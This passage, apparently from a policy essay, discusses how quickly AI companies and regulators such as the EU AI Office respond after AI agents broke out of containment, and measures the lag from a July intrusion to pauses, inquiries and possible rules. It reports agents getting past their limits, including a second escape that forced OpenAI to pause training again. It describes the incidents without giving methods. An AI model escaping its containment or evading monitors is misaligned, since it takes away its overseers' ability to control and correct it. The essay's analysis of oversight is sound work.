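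Nobody can yet calculate the gap between the rules and the best or median company, because nobody has published a comparison of how well companies contain their agents. FAR.AI compared safeguards against misuse, and a similar comparison for test environments would be at least as useful. The age of the named methods is easy to estimate but is of little use as a measure, because security teams have used virtual machines and intrusion detection for decades and both are still worth having. Nobody can yet judge whether reviews happen on time either, since the Code's first review is not due until the summer of 2027.

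Update lag is difficult to measure because it starts when someone shows that a better practice works. The intrusions showed that existing containment could fail, but not which improvement would have stopped them. If we count from the intrusion on 9 July anyway, OpenAI announced its first pause after 40 days, and the AI Office asked about containment after 46 days. After almost five months, there was still no new binding text on containment. The delay would be about 13 months if the Commission approved a revised Code in August 2027, and 21 months if New York finished a rule in April 2028.

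The companies changed their practices before any public body changed its requirements, but their changes were voluntary and reversible. OpenAI restarted the training it had paused in August, then had to pause again in September after another agent got past its limits, which shows that a quick response can be inadequate. The lack of a new rule after five months is also weak evidence that regulators failed, because a containment standard written in August might have required an inadequate method.

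One case can't show how fast either side usually is. The intrusions were public and embarrassing, and the companies had their own reasons to prevent more of them, such as the risk of lawsuits. A monitor that slowly became less reliable would probably get much less attention. The AI Office was also lucky with the timing, since its powers took effect 24 days after the attack began. If the attack had happened in July 2025, the office would have had to wait more than a year to send a formal request.

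Estimating a typical lag would require a record of many such lessons, including those that never reach the news. Virkkunen has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion are likely to recur, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The AI Office could start the record now by noting, for each incident, when it learned of the problem, which requirement applied, whether the company had followed it, and when any new requirement took effect.
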